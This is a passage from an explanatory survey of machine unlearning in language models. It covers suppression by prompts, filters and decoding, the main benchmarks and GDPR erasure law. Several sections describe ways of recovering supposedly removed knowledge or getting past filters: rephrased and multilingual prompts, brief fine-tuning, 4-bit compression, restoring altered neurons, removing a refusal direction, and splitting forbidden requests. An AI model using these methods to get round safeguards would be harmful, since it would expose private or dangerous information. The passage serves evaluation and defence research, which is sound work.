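|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 47.5 |
| WMDP cyber security | 44.0 | 28.2 | 37.4 |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8 | 45.8 | 35.3 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 | 56.6 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 25.9 | 48.2 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 | 64.0 |

RMU suppressed dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity much more strongly, but it also did far more damage to knowledge of related harmless subjects. The chemistry comparison is probably unfair to RMU because the WMDP researchers chose not to target chemistry.

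### System prompts

A system prompt is text that the developer writes and the system places before every user's message. To suppress Harry Potter, the guardrail researchers instructed the model to answer as if it had never known the books. This halved Llama2-7b's score for familiarity with them, a smaller drop than Eldan and Russinovich achieved with 20 steps of fine-tuning. The instruction worked better on more capable models. With it, GPT-4 scored lower than all the Llama 2 models, including the fine-tuned ones.

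The instruction also lowered Llama2-7b's accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test unrelated to Harry Potter, from 57.7% to 18.9%, which is worse than guessing among the test's four options. When the model was fine-tuned for 120 steps instead, it scored 55.7%. The instruction made little difference on two of the other three tests.

On TOFU, a one-line instruction didn't change the model's answers at all. Prompts will probably work best on famous subjects because, as Liu argues in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, a model needs a good deal of information about a subject to imitate ignorance of it convincingly. He also points out that using prompts to protect an obscure person's address is risky. If the company writes "Never say that Hanne Brock lives at 9 Mill Lane" into the system prompt, it supplies the address in every conversation, even to a model that might never have memorised it. A vaguer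 instruction not to discuss where she lives would avoid this but still draw attention to her.

### In-context unlearning

Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, put deliberately false examples in the prompt. They worked mostly with models fine-tuned to classify short texts, for instance to label film reviews as positive or negative. To suppress the influence of one training review, they built the prompt as follows:

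1. Start with that review and a wrong label.
2. Add two to six other reviews with their correct labels.
3. Add the text that the user wants to classify.

The wrong label makes the model less confident about the targeted review, and the correct examples keep it from overcorrecting. The researchers tested whether an attacker could distinguish suppressed reviews from reviews the model had never been trained on. On a model with 1.1 billion weights, their method resisted the attacker better than gradient ascent in 14 of 16 comparisons.

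The results on question answering were less encouraging. With ten deletions, the share of suppressed examples that the attacker correctly identified fell from 2.47% to 1.40% (the ideal is 1%), but the model's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 60.3%.

The prompt has to contain the example that the company wants to suppress. When Pawelczyk and colleagues used a random example instead, the method worked much less well. The company would therefore have to keep the data it was supposed to delete and send it to the model with every question, and an attacker might be able to extract it from the prompt. Long lists of deletions also make the prompt impractically long. The researchers suggest using the method as a patch until the company can update or retrain the model. They leave open whether it would work for free-form text, as Brock would need it to.

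### Corrupted embeddings

Before a language model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a classifier to flag prompts about the target, then alter the first number in each token's embedding so that the model responds to a garbled version of the question. They wanted to imitate a retrained model, which would rarely give a stock reply, so they did not use one, although it would have been simpler.

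A single number, $\sigma$, sets the strength of the corruption. The tuning procedure runs the model with a slightly larger and a slightly smaller $\sigma$, then adjusts $\sigma$ toward whichever value gives a score closer to the one expected from a retrained model. On multiple-choice tests, the target is the score of random guessing.

The value of $\sigma$ was tuned on a model with 7 billion weights and then used unchanged on much larger ones. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V2-Chat, which has 236 billion weights, fell from 76.5% to 23.2% on WMDP's biology questions, while its MMLU score stayed at 74.7%. On TOFU, the system's answers were almost indistinguishable from a retrained model's, and the classifier produced no false positives, so the model's other abilities didn't suffer.

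TOFU is an easy test for such a classifier because nearly every question contains the name of exactly one writer. Liu and colleagues also trained the classifier on the whole forget set, though weight-editing methods train on it too. The WMDP result is stronger evidence because they trained on synthetic questions and tested on the real ones. However, random guessing may be the wrong target, since a model retrained without papers on dangerous pathogens could probably answer some of the questions using general biology.

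### Altered next-token probabilities

The system can also correct the model's output one token at a time. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, run two small language models alongside the large one. On TOFU, they trained one small model, $p$, on all the data and the other, $q$, on the retain set only. The difference between the two serves as an estimate of how retraining would change the large model, $P$. For each possible next token $x$, the system replaces $P(x)$ with

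$$\hat{Q}(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose that after "Hanne Brock lives on", the large model gives "Mill" a probability of 80% and "Station" 20%. The small model trained with the parish newsletter gives "Mill" 50%, and the one trained without it gives "Mill" 5%. Both give "Station" 10%. With $\alpha = 1$, the system multiplies the large model's probability for "Mill" by 0.1, leaves "Station" unchanged, and rescales the two probabilities so they add up to 100%, which lowers "Mill" to 29%. With $\alpha = 1.5$, close to the best value in Merchant and Levy's tests, "Mill" falls to 11%.

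*UCD* (2025) shows that under one strong assumption this method can reproduce the retrained model's probabilities exactly. The change in log-probability between the two small models must always be the same multiple, $m$, of the change that retraining would cause in the large model. Setting $\alpha = 1/m$ then gives the retrained model's probabilities. The assumption is doubtful for a rare fact such as Brock's address. If neither small model memorised the newsletter, both give "Mill" the same probability, so the system makes no correction.

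Using small models of one billion weights, Merchant and Levy clearly outperformed earlier methods on TOFU. On news articles from MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, they did slightly better than the strongest rivals on questions about the articles but worse at preventing word-for-word copying, which simple filters can block very effectively. TOFU suits the method because its writers enter the model during fine-tuning, so a small model without them is easy to make. For Brock, the company would need a small model that had never been trained on the forty documents.

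Running the two small models increases the computation per token by a fraction of about $2n/N$, where $n$ is the number of weights in each small model and $N$ is the number in the large one. Two models with one billion weights each add about 29% to the computation for a model with seven billion, but less than 3% for one with 70 billion.

*Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) obtains the correction differently. It starts with two identical small models, so the correction is initially zero, and trains one of them until the combined system avoids the target. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* criticizes this training for using the same kind of loss that makes edited models collapse. It proposes a single assistant model that learns the forget set and forgets the retain set. The system subtracts the assistant's scores from the large model's, which lowers the score of any token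 that both models rate highly.

Merchant and Levy also trained the large model to imitate its own corrected output, after which it no longer needed the small models. The trained model kept most of the improvement. This training turned output suppression into weight editing, so a company could use the correction right away and build it into the weights later.

### Output filters

An output filter checks the finished answer before the user receives it. The guardrail researchers tested four such filters on TOFU. The table shows how often the system withheld answers about the writers it was supposed to forget, and how often it still correctly answered questions about other writers.

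| Filter | 2 writers: withheld | 2 writers: others answered | 20 writers: withheld | 20 writers: others answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95% | 99.8% | 92.2% | 99.5% |
| Llama2-7b | 82.5% | 75.3% | 92.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama2-7b with a trained classifier | 97% | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| Keyword search for names | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |

As the list of names grew, plain Llama2-7b blocked most legitimate answers. GPT-4 did well, but a hospital, for example, couldn't send patients' records to an outside company's model for checking.

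Keyword search roughly matched GPT-4 on TOFU, but this result reflects the design of TOFU more than the strength of keyword search. If a user asked where the author of one of Brock's novels lives, the answer could contain her address without her name, so a search for her name would miss it. The company could search for the address instead, but it would then have to store the address and anticipate the many ways of writing it. An output filter also needs an informative answer to examine. Answers on WMDP are single letters, so the filter had to be applied to the questions.

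"Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs" concludes that simple guardrails can achieve results comparable to fine-tuning, and that researchers should try them before claiming success for methods that need more computation. It does not present guardrails as a general solution or claim that they meet formal definitions of unlearning. Its tests assume users who ask ordinary questions through an API and don't try to trick the system. The filters would fail TOFU's statistical comparison with a retrained model, but the paper considers that comparison less relevant to ordinary users, who would never have access to both models.

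### The case for suppression

Building a filter takes few resources, and the amount needn't grow with the size of the model. Filters are also easy to reverse. If a filter meant for one Hanne Brock blocks another person with the same name, the company can change the rule that afternoon, whereas undoing a weight edit may mean restoring an older copy of the model and repeating every later edit.

Suppression can also block latent information. In Gray and Smith's example, a filter could keep the conclusion that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday out of the output, while both sentences that imply it stay in the training data.

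One argument for filters is that a user can use the prompt to supply knowledge the model has forgotten or never learned. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning*. They imagine a model that has perfectly unlearned the concept of a tiger. It can still process the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", so a user can define a new word for a big striped cat and ask questions about it. The developer could also remove "striped", but the model would then do worse on zebras.

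Even exact unlearning can't stop a user from reintroducing a concept by defining it in the prompt, because a model that never trained on tigers could still follow a definition of one. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to forbid a subject will need filters whatever they do to the weights. Their paper doesn't measure how often such prompts succeed. The argument is persuasive for simple concepts, but a user who wanted help with a weapon that is difficult to build might have to supply so much missing knowledge that unlearning would still be a real obstacle.

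The argument covers only forbidden content and excludes privacy. If somebody pastes the parish newsletter into a chatbot and asks for Brock's address, even a retrained model can find it, but that person already has the newsletter. A filter that blocks supplied information may also withhold the result when Brock asks the chatbot to tidy up a letter containing her own address. Weight editing can have a similar side effect. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) reports that existing methods can impair a model's use of forgotten facts when a user supplies them.

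### The limits of suppression

A filter has to recognise what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter for images of Spiderman probably has to be trained on images of Spiderman. Even if the developer removed him completely from the image model, the system as a whole would still contain information about him.

Blocking an answer can also give information away. Shumailov and colleagues note that a refusal to explain one chemical recipe may reveal to a malicious user which recipes are worth pursuing. A stock reply that appears only for Hanne Brock suggests that the company has something to hide about her. A filter that checks each question separately may also miss a forbidden request if a user splits it into harmless-looking questions and combines the answers.

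At least one expert at the Future of Privacy Forum's roundtable stressed that users can get around suppression filters, and argued that what a model stores matters even if the model doesn't routinely output it. The guardrail researchers reply that fine-tuning is fragile too, and that nobody has conclusively shown it to be harder to defeat than guardrails. This is a fair defense of filters against weight editing, but not against exact unlearning, which leaves nothing from the forget set in the weights to recover.

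Filters also protect only the system that contains them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter, the system prompt or the small correcting models, and ask for Brock's address. Suppression therefore suits a company that keeps its weights on its own servers much better than one that publishes them.

### What developers use

According to Gray and Smith, most developers relied on suppression in mid-2025 because finding all the relevant data was difficult and the alternatives were expensive and could damage the model's other abilities. Some of that suppression may have involved fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights.

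The roundtable's account agrees with Liu's observation a year earlier that developers seemed to be relying on prompts, content moderation and custom training, rather than unlearning algorithms, to keep their models from reproducing copyrighted text. Developers may have changed their methods since.

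## Tests that tell removed information from hidden information

Suppose the company edits its model's weights, and the model no longer gives Hanne Brock's address when asked. Either the edit removed the address from the weights, or the address is still there and the edit keeps the usual prompts from retrieving it. The reply looks the same in both cases. Most popular benchmarks score replies, and only some of them compare the edited model with a retrained one.

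### What the benchmarks measure

TOFU makes that comparison most directly. Because its 200 writers are invented, researchers can easily train a model that has never met some of them. For each question about a forgotten writer, they look at how probable the edited model finds a reworded version of the correct answer and several wrong answers, adjusted for length. From these they compute a truth ratio:

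$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of the wrong answers}}{\text{probability of the reworded correct answer}}$$

Suppose the correct answer is that a writer's father was a florist. A model that retains this fact might give the correct answer a probability of 0.2 and the wrong ones 0.02 on average, so its truth ratio is 0.02/0.2, or 0.1. A model that never trained on the writer should not particularly favour "florist", so its ratio will be closer to 1. It won't be exactly 1, because some jobs are more common than others, so the target is a retrained model's ratios. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the unlearned and retrained models' distributions of ratios. TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of that test. A value near 1 means the two sets of ratios look alike.

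Forget quality is a coarse score when the forget set is small. With two writers, the set has only 40 questions, and increasing the largest gap from five questions to six lowers the score from 0.919 to 0.765. The gap has to reach 13 questions, almost a third of the total, before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 20 writers and 400 questions, a gap of about a tenth of the total is enough.

Yoon and colleagues compared what TOFU and three other benchmarks reward:

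| Benchmark | What the model should forget | What counts as success | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented writers | Truth ratios like a retrained model's | Yes |
| MUSE | Specified training texts | Six criteria, including no word-for-word copying, no knowledge of the content and no privacy leakage | For privacy leakage, but not for copying or knowledge |
| RWKU | Real-world knowledge | Failure on fill-in-the-blank questions, ordinary questions and adversarial prompts, plus membership inference | No |
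| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge | Low accuracy on multiple-choice questions | No |

MUSE scores copying and knowledge with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the correct one, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent. Lower scores count as better forgetting.

| Model | Answer | Words shared, of 7 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Hanne Brock lives at 9 Mill Lane | 7 | 1.00 |
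| Retrained | Hanne Brock lives at 22 Station Road | 4 | 0.57 |
| Trained to refuse every question about her | I can't help with that | 0 | 0.00 |

The refusing model gets a perfect score, higher than the retrained model's, although its weights may encode the address as strongly as before. TOFU's truth ratio would probably detect this, since a model can refuse to answer and still assign the true address a higher probability than false ones. But Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and only check whether the correct answer has stopped appearing.

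The current version of WMDP contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions, according to *The WMDP Benchmark*. This format is a further weakness, because a model that can no longer pick the right letter may still explain the subject in its own words. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) concludes that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning has worked, and adds questions that require written answers.

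Benchmarks can miss damage caused by unlearning as well as knowledge that survives it. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for questions that the original model could answer and edited models could not, in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. In the worst case, 98.7% of their test cases produced irrelevant or nonsensical replies. This is not the failure rate for ordinary questions, because they were searching for such gaps. Still, a retrained model should have far fewer of them.

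### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether an outsider can tell that a particular text was in the training data. Models usually predict text they trained on better than new text, so an attacker ranks documents by how well the model predicts them and guesses that the top-ranked ones were in the training data. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training document ranks above a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

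A membership inference attack on the forty documents about Brock should have the same AUC against an unlearned model as against a model retrained without them. That AUC may not be 0.5, because parish newsletters are full of stock phrases and may be easy for any model to predict. If the retrained model has an AUC of 0.6, the edited model should have 0.6 too. MUSE therefore runs the attack on both models and compares the results.

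An AUC below 0.5 also helps an attacker identify the documents. If the edit made them so improbable that the AUC fell to 0.3, reversing the ranking would raise it to 0.7. Gradient ascent is likely to cause this, because it keeps lowering the probability of the forget set.

This test checks for documents, and a model that passes it may still retain the facts in them. The model may respond to the newsletter as it would to unfamiliar text and still give the address when someone asks for it in different words.

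### Rephrased questions

Recovery tests try to bring back the missing information. They need a control, which is the same test run on a model retrained without the forget set. If the retrained model produces the "forgotten" answer as often as the unlearned model, or learns it as quickly, the answer came from a guess, a retained document or the test itself rather than from the forget set.

The mildest recovery test is to ask for the same information in another way. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, reports such a test on TOFU. Microsoft Research presented the experiment to a wider audience as *Forgotten, or just hidden?* on November 30, 2026.

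They fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the biographies of all 200 writers and then applied six methods to it. Four edit the weights: NPO, its variant SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which penalises the true answer while rewarding plausible alternatives. The other two leave the weights unchanged. In-context unlearning puts false examples in the prompt, and SPUL adds a few learned artificial embeddings in front of it.

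The table shows forget quality for each forget set size. For two writers, it also shows a privacy score based on membership inference, where zero is best, and the rate at which strategic prompts recovered answers.

| Method | Forget quality, 2 writers | 10 writers | 20 writers | Privacy score | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 29.4 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 4.3 | 74.7% |
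| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | −5.4 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | −29.9 | 84.3% |
| In-context unlearning | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | −25.4 | not tested |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | −22.9 | not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | – | – | 87.5% |

The prompt-based methods performed much worse as the forget set grew, but the scores their own developers used didn't reflect this. SPUL's "forget accuracy" stayed near 60% throughout, while its forget quality dropped almost to zero. NPO's results depended on the test. Its truth ratios looked much like a retrained model's, but its privacy score was far from zero.

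For the recovery test, Gupta and colleagues put each of the 40 questions about two writers to the four edited models in eight styles, producing 320 replies per method. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A third scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and anything above 0.2 counted as a recovery. The recovery rate varied widely with style, from 45% when AltPO's model answered multiple-choice questions to 95% when RMU's model completed a passage. SimNPO had almost perfect forget quality, but its recovery rate was only about 13 percentage points below that of the unedited model.

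These rates are hard to interpret because no retrained model was tested for recovery. A model never trained on the two writers might also score above 0.2 quite often. If a retrained model scored 70% on this test, NPO's 72.8% would be close to ideal. The paper's main example of a recovery is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the writers, was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his name. Another recovered fact is that he is male. The scoring model also gave 0.739 to a reply that said his parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. A human annotator who checked ten replies disagreed with the automatic verdict on three.

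Some of the recovered answers were clearly not guesses. The NPO model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how the second writer's parents had shaped his style. So the edits left some of the information in the weights, though the experiment doesn't measure how much.

Simply translating the questions recovered little. Gupta and colleagues asked them in seven other languages, and only 33 of 1,116 replies, about 3%, shared enough words with the correct answer to count as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Word overlap is a crude measure across languages. If the reference answers stayed in English, a correct reply in Arabic would not have counted as a leak.

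The experiment covered one model family, and the recovery test used only the smallest forget set. Biographies of invented people appear in one place in the training data, but Brock's address might appear in several forms.

### Brief further training

Some information that questioning doesn't bring out returns after a little more training. Further training can therefore test whether information was only hidden, but it may also teach the model the answer. To avoid this, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split the facts that an edit was supposed to remove into two groups, so that knowing one group doesn't help in guessing the other. They fine-tuned the edited model on the first group and tested it on the second.

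Suppose a developer has tried to make a model forget the birthdays of 100 people. A tester fine-tunes the model on the real birthdays of 80 of them and asks about the other 20. A retrained model would learn to answer with a date, but could only guess which one. If the edited model gets most of the 20 right, their birthdays must still have been in its weights.

Deeb and Roger applied this test in 2024 to gradient ascent, RMU and training on incorrect facts. For information learned in pretraining, it recovered at least 88% of the models' pre-edit accuracy, as long as the edit had left their other abilities largely intact. At 88% recovery, a model that originally answered 70% of the questions correctly would return to about 62%.

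A test like this should also find information that is known to be present. An update to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the same project, describes such a check. The researchers trained birthdays into one set of a model's layers, then ran gradient ascent only on other layers. This left the layers that had learned the birthdays unchanged, and further training brought the birthdays back.

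According to a summary by MATS, the research programme that supported Deeb, the paper warns that tests on facts learned in fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts learned in pretraining. Models learn about TOFU's writers in fine-tuning. The parish newsletter was probably in the pretraining data, so recovering Brock's address could be easier than the TOFU results suggest.

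The extra training can use data unrelated to the forgotten subject. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* reports that edited models' weaknesses differ substantially depending on whether the training data is related to that subject, so a developer has to test both kinds.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a March 2026 preprint, reports an example of this with unrelated data. It tested commercial models whose developers had trained them not to recite books, rather than models edited to forget them. According to Tishler's *Verbatim Recall In LLMs* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on a harmless writing task and tested them on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. Before fine-tuning, the models recited almost nothing. Afterwards, they reproduced up to 85–90% of a book that was not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning GPT-4o only on Haruki Murakami's novels was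 enough to make it recite books by dozens of other authors.

In the preprint's control experiments, according to IBTimes UK's *Researchers Challenge OpenAI Defence After Claiming ChatGPT Can Output Near-Verbatim Copies*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels drew out long copied passages about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories produced virtually none, so the writing task alone wasn't enough to draw them out. The fine-tuning data didn't include the recovered books, so the models must have memorised them earlier.

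Poisoned data lets a tester check unlearning with ordinary prompts and no recovery step. After the developer tries to unlearn the planted examples, the tester checks whether the trigger still works. It should not work in a model retrained without those examples, because nothing else in the data links the trigger to the response. Suppose the trigger works 90% of the time before unlearning, 1% of the time in a retrained model and 50% of the time after an edit. The edit has removed about half of the effect. Existing methods often failed this test in experiments by Pawelczyk and others. Shankar and colleagues consider planted associations the hardest kind for gradient-based methods to remove.

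Newer methods score better, but so far mostly on less demanding tests. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that keeps the probability of forgotten answers at or below 0.01 for all three sizes of TOFU's forget set while preserving the model's usefulness. The method's ranking against others held up on paraphrased and restructured questions. The paper reports only a limited test of further training, with a single run.

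### Reduced numerical precision

Developers often compress a model before using it, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. This can accidentally undo an edit. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. Suppose those values are 0.1 apart, and an edit moved one weight from 0.42 to 0.38. Both numbers round to 0.4, so the compressed weight is the same as it would have been without the edit.

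Compression is a useful test because it adds no information. Rounding a retrained model's weights can't give it Brock's address, so if the address appears only after an edited model is compressed, the edited weights must have contained it. *Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* describes a 2024 experiment in which 4-bit compression restored a substantial fraction of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. A developer who tests only the full-precision model would miss this, even though users may run a compressed copy. Larger edits would survive the rounding but would be more likely to harm the model's other abilities.

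### Restoring internal activity

Researchers who have the weights can also examine what an edit did inside the network. In November 2026, through Anthropic's research fellows programme, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap studied 23 publicly available models that developers had edited to forget how to carry out cyberattacks, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). The models' accuracy on WMDP's 1,987 cyber security questions had fallen towards random guessing, while their general performance had held up.

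Shone and Dunlap then rescored the same questions by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

The edits that scored best on the standard test worked much like a backdoor. After the edit, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on text about cyber security but showed little activity on other text. Their activity added noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer. Models edited with gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods instead seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the end, and the damage spread to text on other subjects.

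*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* also compares edits to backdoors, and notes that one word associated with the forgotten subject can disrupt the model's answer to an otherwise harmless question. If the company edited its model in this way, the word "Brock" might disrupt its answer to a question about badgers.

In some of the models, Shone and Dunlap restored a small group of altered neurons and got many of the lost answers back. According to Inc. Russia, the group was a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons, and the recovery was partial. This test can be misleading, because restoring neurons also restores any information stored in their original weights. But this group was only about 0.01% of the neurons, and restoring randomly chosen ones had almost no effect. Together with the burst of activity on cyber security text, this suggests that the altered neurons had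 been blocking answers that other parts of the network still held.

The study has no retrained control. One would be hard to define for WMDP because nobody has listed the training documents from which the models learned about cyberattacks. A model that had never trained on such documents might still rank many correct answers first, using general knowledge of computing. Nine of the 23 models also didn't meet the criterion. Because the questions are multiple choice, the results don't show whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

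*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested whether six models edited to forget dangerous biology retain the knowledge and simply refuse to answer. The test looks for a direction in a model's activations that is associated with refusal, and removes it. Only one of the six had a clean direction of this kind, and removing it cut that model's refusals from 98% to zero. In the other five, something more complicated than refusal keeps the knowledge from appearing.

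### What a recovery proves

If a test recovers information from an edited model but not from a model retrained without the data, the edited weights still contained that information. One such result is enough to refute a claim that the edit removed it. Without the retrained model for comparison, the result shows only that the edited model can produce the answer. That matters to Brock, because her visitors don't care where the model learned her address, but it is little evidence of what the edit did.

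Failing to recover information is much weaker evidence than recovering it, since another test might succeed. When Gupta and colleagues compared their edited models question by question, leaks from one model hardly predicted leaks from another, with correlations from −0.02 to 0.29. A developer therefore can't assume that an edited model is safe because it withstands the questions that made another model leak.

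A model may also fail to relearn something because its developer has made it hard to fine-tune. According to the update on the birthday experiments, such protection would make the test much harder to apply, but attackers have broken every existing version. Lê Khắc Như Uyên, who studies robust unlearning at RMIT University Vietnam, says in Báo Mới's *AI có thực sự biết quên hay chỉ giả vờ quên?* that no test can yet guarantee that a model has forgotten something. Exact unlearning avoids the problem because its guarantee comes from the retraining procedure.

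How much a recovery matters depends on who could carry it out. Any user can rephrase a question, but restoring neurons requires a copy of the weights. Further training requires either the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Shankar and colleagues note that most published evaluations assume an attacker who can only send prompts, and argue that this understates the threat in most real deployments. A company that publishes its model's weights should assume that somebody will try all of these methods.

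### Making removal last

One proposal for making an edit permanent is distillation, which means training a new network from random weights to imitate the edited model, using only that model's outputs. If those outputs never reveal Brock's address, the new network cannot learn it from them, even if the old weights still contain it, so further training has nothing to revive. Merchant and Levy's experiment, in which a model learned to imitate its own corrected output, is not distillation in this sense because the model started from its original weights.

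Distillation is expensive because the company has to pay for another large training run, although the small edit means it doesn't have to find every document. The argument also assumes that the edited model's outputs carry no trace of the information. The edited models in the Microsoft study revealed answers under some prompts, and a fresh network trained on those replies would learn from them. Even an output that doesn't state the address may give "Mill" a slightly higher probability than it would have if the model had never seen the address. The new network would also copy any damage from the edit, so it would resemble the edited model more than the retrained reference.

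Developers can also keep information out of the weights from the start by filtering the training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find and remove harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on what was left. The models kept their useful abilities, but the margin by which they beat random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%. For example, if an ordinary model scored 10 percentage points above guessing, the filtered one would score about 6.7 points above it.

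The remainder may come from harmful documents that the classifier missed or from harmless ones that let a model work out the same facts. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* raises the second possibility, and questions whether a filter can stop a large model from guessing forbidden facts without harming its performance on related subjects. It also points out that experiments on small models don't fully predict what a large one can infer, so the developer has to get the filter right on the first attempt or repeat the full training run.

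Shone and Dunlap suspect that a trained model may be unable to forget everything about a subject like cyber security, and suggest separating such knowledge during training. Anthropic described one way to do this in July 2026, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The method trains a model so that knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses collects in particular modules, which the developer can switch on or off. Unlike filtering, it lets the developer keep the knowledge for users with a good reason to need it.

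According to Anthropic's account of the method, called GRAM, the researchers haven't tried it on a model of the largest size, and they measured how well the model predicts text rather than how well it performs real tasks. They also acknowledge that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including filtering, can separate them cleanly.

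## What privacy law, copyright law and misuse prevention require

How thoroughly information must be removed from a model depends on the reason for removing it. Hanne Brock wants strangers to stop turning up at her house. A songwriter may object to a copy of her lyrics in the weights even if no user ever sees it. A developer worried about weapons cares about what a malicious user can get out of the model, regardless of where the model learned it.

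### The five mismatches

In a position paper that appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, Bogen and colleagues set out five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods can do:

1. Suppressing outputs doesn't replace removing training data.
2. Removing training data doesn't reliably keep the content out of the outputs.
3. A model is not the same thing as its outputs.
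4. A model is not the same thing as what people do with its outputs.
5. Both removal and suppression can have unintended consequences.

If a law requires data to be removed from a model, an output filter can't comply, because the weights still depend on the data. Bogen and colleagues add that any method without a guarantee of removal would probably fall short too, including approximate weight editing. If a law covers only what users see, changing the model or the system around it may be enough.

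The second mismatch is the reverse problem, as in CommonCanvas's drawings of Mickey Mouse. A developer could try to fix it by deleting more. To stop an image model from drawing Spiderman, the developer could remove everything to do with comic books, spiders, red and blue, and the human form. This might work, but it would also remove most of what makes the model useful.

The third mismatch affects testing, because researchers usually judge changes to a model by prompting it rather than examining its weights. The fourth concerns harmless answers that someone uses to cause harm. The fifth can arise, for example, when deleting a set of facts from the training data changes the model's answers about facts that seem unrelated.

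Brock might reasonably want both removal and suppression. Retraining without the parish newsletter would remove its influence on the weights, and a filter would block her address if the model had also learned it from a document the company missed.

### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when the company has processed it unlawfully. Exceptions include some for research and legal obligations. The article clearly covers the forty documents in the company's dataset. Whether it also covers the model depends on whether the weights count as personal data. Bogen and colleagues note that machine learning researchers often assume they do, and that requiring a company to delete a whole model because one person asked would be an extreme reading of the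 law.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, said in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to decide case by case, considering every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The GDPR doesn't apply to the operation of an anonymous model, so Brock would have nothing in it to erase.

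This test is hard to pass with a filter alone, because a filter reduces what users can get through queries but doesn't prevent direct extraction from the weights. Weight editing might reduce both risks, but the company would have to show that the edit withstands attack. In Deeb and Roger's tests, brief further training restored most of what edits had seemed to remove. Under the opinion, regulators should also consider how the company releases the model, so it should be harder to call weights anonymous if they are published than if they are kept on a guarded server.

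In July 2026 the EDPB adopted new guidelines on anonymisation. The Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping* (2026) explains that whether data is anonymous depends on context, and on whether somebody can single out a person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person. The guidelines also take account of a September 2025 ruling on anonymous data by the EU's highest court, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) from the IDPC, the Maltese regulator. Neither announcement gives a general answer for language models.

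If a company trained its model unlawfully, regulators can fine it or order it to erase the data involved. If erasing part of the dataset isn't possible, they can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself. Any order must be proportionate, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) tells regulators to consider technical and financial feasibility, including whether the company could retrain the model instead.

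The EDPB's opinion also lists output filters, "unlearning techniques" and training that tries to remove or suppress personal data as extra safeguards. A company may use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's rights don't outweigh, and these safeguards can help it meet that test. The opinion warns companies not to confuse them with what the law already requires. Because the list is part of the analysis of legitimate interest, it doesn't establish that filters are a way to comply with Article 17.

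### Retraining or a filter: the French regulator's position

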